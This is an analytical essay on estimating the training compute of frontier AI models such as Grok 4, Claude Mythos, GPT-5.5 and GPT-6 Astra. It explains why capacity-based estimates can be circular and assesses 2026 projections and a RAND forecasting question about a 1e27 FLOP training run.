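The largest known training run is still Grok 4, from July 2025, at about 5e26 FLOP. Epoch AI describes it that way in a summary that also links to survey data from July 2026. If the record had grown fivefold a year, it would have been about ten times higher by December 2026.

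The lack of a newer record probably reflects missing information more than a pause in training. Parts of the summary are also out of date. It gives the largest data center about 700,000 H100e, while Epoch AI's dashboard, updated November 5, 2026, gives 1.5 million. The dashboard has the same fivefold growth rate but lists no newer record.

The table adds estimates for other models. The estimate for Claude Mythos Preview, which belongs to a tier of Anthropic models above Opus, comes from Greenblatt's *My picture of the present in AI* (2026). Those for Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.5 come from Nesov's *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* (2026). The other four come from Epoch AI's list of models above 1e25 FLOP.

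| Model | Estimate (FLOP) | Method | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Behemoth | 5.2e25 | Parameters and tokens | High precision, but preliminary |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4e25 | Benchmark scores | Low precision |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5e26 | Comparison with other models | Speculative |
| Grok 3 | 4.6e26 | Training time, hardware and company statements | High precision |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5e26, revised from 1e27 | A third of an Amazon cluster for three months | "I'd guess" |
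| Claude Mythos 5 | 1.3e27 | A share of a typical company's power | "Probably" |
| GPT-5.5 | up to 1.3e27 | The same | "Possibly" |

There seem to be no published training compute estimates for Claude Fable or Gemini 4. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement for its September 2026 model, gives dozens of benchmark scores but no training compute, parameter count or run length.

Epoch AI's database gives even "confident" estimates a 90% interval of a factor of 3 in either direction, and "likely" ones a factor of 10. The largest estimate in the table is only 2.6 times Grok 4's 5e26 FLOP, so these estimates are too uncertain to show which model used the most training compute.

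Estimates of GPT-4.5's training compute depend heavily on the method. The midpoints of Epoch AI's hardware ranges, 63,000 H100s for 122 days, give about 2.5e26 FLOP at 39% utilization, four times the estimate from benchmark scores. Even the low end of every hardware input, with 30% utilization, gives 9e25 FLOP, which is still above the benchmark estimate.

### Why agreement can be circular

Greenblatt first based the Mythos estimate on Anthropic's overall supply of compute, then revised it using Amazon's Rainier cluster. With about 500,000 Trainium2 chips, Rainier could perform 1.7e27 FLOP per month at its 8-bit peak:

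1.7e27 FLOP per month × 3 months × 1/3 × 0.30 ≈ 5e26 FLOP

The cluster's capacity is the only input based on evidence. The run length, the share and the utilization are assumptions that aren't based on anything Anthropic disclosed about Mythos. At 15% utilization of the 8-bit peak, the central value given earlier for pretraining, the estimate would be 2.5e26 FLOP.

In a comment on Greenblatt's post, Nesov suggested that Mythos and "Spud", the internal name of GPT-5.5, were each trained with about 1e27 FLOP. The exact result was 1.3e27, which Nesov later applied to Mythos 5. It came from the same calculation as Nesov's 2026 forecast in the previous section, so it cannot be used to check that forecast.

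A second method can be circular too. Nesov reasoned that a model trained with 1e27 FLOP would work best with about 1.2 trillion active parameters and 120 training tokens for each. Putting these values into the counting formula gives:

6 × 1.2e12 parameters × 1.44e14 tokens ≈ 1.0e27 FLOP

This looks like confirmation, but Nesov derived the parameters and tokens from the compute. The formula only reverses that step.

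Epoch AI can estimate training compute from benchmark scores, which avoids cluster arithmetic. It fits a curve relating scores to compute for models whose compute is known, then uses the curve to estimate compute for other models. This method overestimates compute when a developer has better algorithms or data. When Epoch AI tested it on DeepSeek-V2, the estimate was 4.6 times too high. Epoch AI doesn't use the method for reasoning models, which rules out most of the leading models of 2026. The final estimate may also still depend on cluster capacity, because Epoch AI combines the benchmark results with any information about the developer's hardware.

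*Over eight months of progress in two* considered whether a larger training run explained Mythos Preview's unusually large improvement on benchmarks, but its author found no reliable compute estimates for recent models. Estimates inferred from the benchmark scores couldn't have tested this explanation, because they would have depended on the same improvement it was meant to explain.

### What an independent check would need

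Three kinds of disclosure would provide a real test. The table shows how much uncertainty each would leave, using the ranges from earlier sections.

| Disclosure | What remains uncertain | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters and training tokens | Attention and similar details; all of reinforcement learning | about 1.1 for pretraining |
| Chip-hours and chip type | Utilization | 2.9 for a whole run |
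| Number and type of chips, with start and end dates | Utilization and goodput | 3.0 for a whole run |

Partial disclosures are much less useful. According to Nesov, Musk has said that xAI is training models with 6 trillion and 10 trillion parameters at Colossus 2. These are total parameter counts, but calculating training compute requires the number of active parameters and the number of training tokens.

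Llama 4 Behemoth allows a rough test of the methods used here because its training compute figure, 5.2e25 FLOP, comes from its parameter and token counts. An estimator who knew only that Meta had a cluster of 100,000 H100s would have used the central values for pretraining: a 60% share of the site, 95 days, 30% of the BF16 peak and 85% goodput. These give 1.2e26 FLOP, which is too high by a factor of 2.4.

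If the run took place at this cluster, Meta used 32% of it. At the speed Meta reported, the run needed only about 48 days. The central values for site share and training time were both about double these figures, but the assumed speed per chip was too low, which partly canceled the error. The test is limited because Epoch AI made its estimate while Meta was still training the model, and because the low end of the site-share range is based on Behemoth.

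### GPT-5: a larger fleet and a smaller run

OpenAI's fleet was growing quickly when it trained GPT-5, which it released in August 2025. If the growth was steady, the fleet had about 560,000 H100e at the end of March 2025, compared with 210,000 in the middle of GPT-4.5's run. A forecaster who assumed the same fleet share, run length and utilization as for GPT-4.5 would have predicted 2.7 times as much compute for GPT-5. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 very likely used less compute than GPT-4.5, so the forecast would very likely have been more than 2.7 times the actual amount.

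Epoch AI's explanation starts with the rise in returns to post-training. Until 2024, most language models received about 100 times as much pretraining as post-training. New methods for training reasoning models then made tripling post-training at least as useful as tripling pretraining. Epoch AI estimates that these methods also let developers reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining.

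In an example from Epoch AI, a developer could spend $20 million on pretraining instead of $200 million, while still spending $2 million on post-training. The tenfold saving is a rough estimate because it is based on limited data and varies by benchmark.

This shows that OpenAI could outperform GPT-4.5 with less compute, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI didn't apply the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI argues that doing so would have required more experiments and more high-quality training data, which would have taken too long given the pressure from competitors. Anthropic's models, for example, were consistently better at coding than OpenAI's.

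The number of available chips was also a constraint. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025. A pretraining run of 1e27 FLOP would probably have occupied about half of them for three months, which he called "pretty irresponsible" given OpenAI's other needs.

The evidence for a smaller run is indirect because OpenAI hasn't published the compute of either model. Epoch AI infers the difference mainly from what OpenAI had reason and time to do, so the inference depends less on cluster capacity than the Mythos estimates do. Epoch AI also expected OpenAI's next flagship to use more compute than GPT-4.5. Axios gives this some support in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), which reports that OpenAI has called GPT-6 Astra its largest training run ever.

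Other leading models besides GPT-5 also had fairly small training runs. Epoch AI noted that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its compute, while the largest runs grew fivefold each year.

### GPT-5.5: a known site and an unknown run

OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* reports that the company trained GPT-5.5 on GB200 systems at the Stargate site in Abilene. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026) dates the post to April 29. The post identifies the chip, and therefore its peak speed, but omits the number of chips and the length of the run.

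One building at Abilene holds about 50,000 GB200s. In May, Epoch AI estimated the site's IT power at 421 MW, which would support about 200,000. The table combines these counts with the range of run lengths given earlier, assuming 10% of the FP8 peak and 85% goodput.

| Chips in the run | 90 days | 150 days | 270 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 1.7e26 | 2.8e26 | 5.0e26 |
| 100,000 | 3.3e26 | 5.5e26 | 9.9e26 |
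| 200,000 | 6.6e26 | 1.1e27 | 2.0e27 |

The highest value is 12 times the lowest. If utilization could also be anywhere from 6% to 17.5%, possible training compute ranges from 1e26 to 3.5e27 FLOP, a factor of 35, so knowing the site does little to narrow the estimate.

Brockman later said in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that Astra was OpenAI's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs. GPT-5.5 must therefore have used 100,000 or fewer, which rules out the bottom row of the table. That limit also conflicts with the version of Nesov's calculation that uses 200,000 H100s, at least for GPT-5.5. It doesn't affect the version for Mythos, which uses 300,000 Trainium2 chips.

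Using Abilene's current capacity would produce an even larger error. Epoch AI now puts the site at 2.02e21 8-bit operations per second. A 60% share of that for 150 days gives 1.3e27 FLOP, 2.4 times the result for 100,000 chips.

It's also unclear which part of the training took place at Abilene. If OpenAI pretrained the model elsewhere and used Abilene only for reinforcement learning, a calculation based on that site would leave out the pretraining.

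### How the projections for 2026 have done

OpenAI has disclosed more about Astra, though not enough for a precise estimate. The company used more than 100,000 GPUs at its Texas site. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said "~100K+" Grace Blackwells, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* (2026). The article describes these as server racks, but the number must refer to processors, because that many racks would need about 15 GW.

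With exactly 100,000 chips, the worked example's ranges for run length, utilization and goodput give about 5.6e26 FLOP, with an 80% range of 2.6e26 to 1.2e27. With 150,000 chips, the central estimate would be 8.4e26. Astra may therefore have passed Grok 4, but this is another estimate based on capacity, so it can't confirm that.

The dates are uncertain too. *GPT-6*, an unofficial page on the website LifeArchitect, puts the start of training around January 2026 and the end of pretraining around July, with a two-week pause in reinforcement learning in August. About 230 days of training would raise the estimate for 100,000 chips to 8.4e26. OpenAI's definition of the run may also exclude some compute, since other models helped supervise Astra's training.

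The number of chips is a better test than total compute because OpenAI disclosed it directly.

| Projection for 2026 | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Nesov, late 2024: 5e27 FLOP on about 500,000 Blackwells | Astra used somewhat over 100,000 | Hardware much too high for OpenAI |
| Dean, Agent-1: 4e27 FLOP on 650,000 H100e by February | Before Astra, OpenAI had used at most 100,000 GPUs, or 250,000 H100e if they were GB200s | Hardware too high for OpenAI |
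| Nesov, 2026: 1.3e27 FLOP | Mythos 5 estimate comes from the same calculation | None possible |
| Kumar and Manning: two models above 1e27 FLOP by the end of the year | No disclosure from any developer | None possible |
| Josh You: no 1e27 FLOP pretraining run until 2027 | No such run confirmed | None possible |

The first two verdicts apply only to OpenAI. Another company could have trained on more chips without announcing it. Even for OpenAI, "more than 100,000" has no upper limit, although it would be an odd way to describe 400,000 chips.

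According to PC Gamer's report on Nvidia's plans, 400,000 GPUs are due to come online for whatever follows Astra, which is about the number of Blackwells that Nesov's forecast for 2027 assumes. But Abilene's present capacity is equivalent to about 404,000 GB200s, so Huang may have been describing the whole site. Treating the number as the size of the next run would assume a single-run share of 100%.

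### The RAND question on a 1e27 FLOP run

The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) is a public forecasting question about whether developers will pass the threshold by mid-2027. It opened on September 17, 2025, and closes on June 1, 2027. Forecasters give separate probabilities for American and non-American organizations. The public text doesn't include the current probabilities.

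The answer is "Yes" if a model published by May 31, 2027 used at least 1e27 FLOP, according to its developer or Epoch AI. A developer's statement takes precedence. If the developer says nothing, the administrators wait for Epoch AI's estimate. They consult experts or other research organizations only if Epoch AI has stopped making such estimates. If new information shows that a model had already passed the threshold before the question opened, they void the question.

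Epoch AI's confidence rating doesn't affect the result. A "speculative" estimate of 1.1e27 would count as "Yes", even though its 90% interval would run from about 4e25 to 3e28. If developers don't disclose their training compute, forecasters are in effect predicting what Epoch AI will publish, and Epoch AI may have to base its estimate on the same capacity figures the forecasters are using.

The definition of training compute could also determine whether a projection counts as correct when the result is close. Epoch AI includes pretraining in a model's total but records fine-tuning separately, and it counts any distinct later phase that clearly starts from a pretrained model as fine-tuning. A strict reading of this rule could exclude reinforcement learning, which may take a large part of a run's chip-time.

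Astra could already qualify for a "Yes". If its compute follows a lognormal distribution with the range calculated above, the chance that it passed 1e27 FLOP is about 17% with 100,000 chips and 39% with 150,000. A run on 400,000 GB200s would reach the threshold in about 68 days at 10% utilization and 85% goodput. By 2027 the hardware will probably be sufficient, so the answer depends more on whether a developer devotes enough of it to one run, releases the model in time, and discloses enough to show whether the run passed the threshold.
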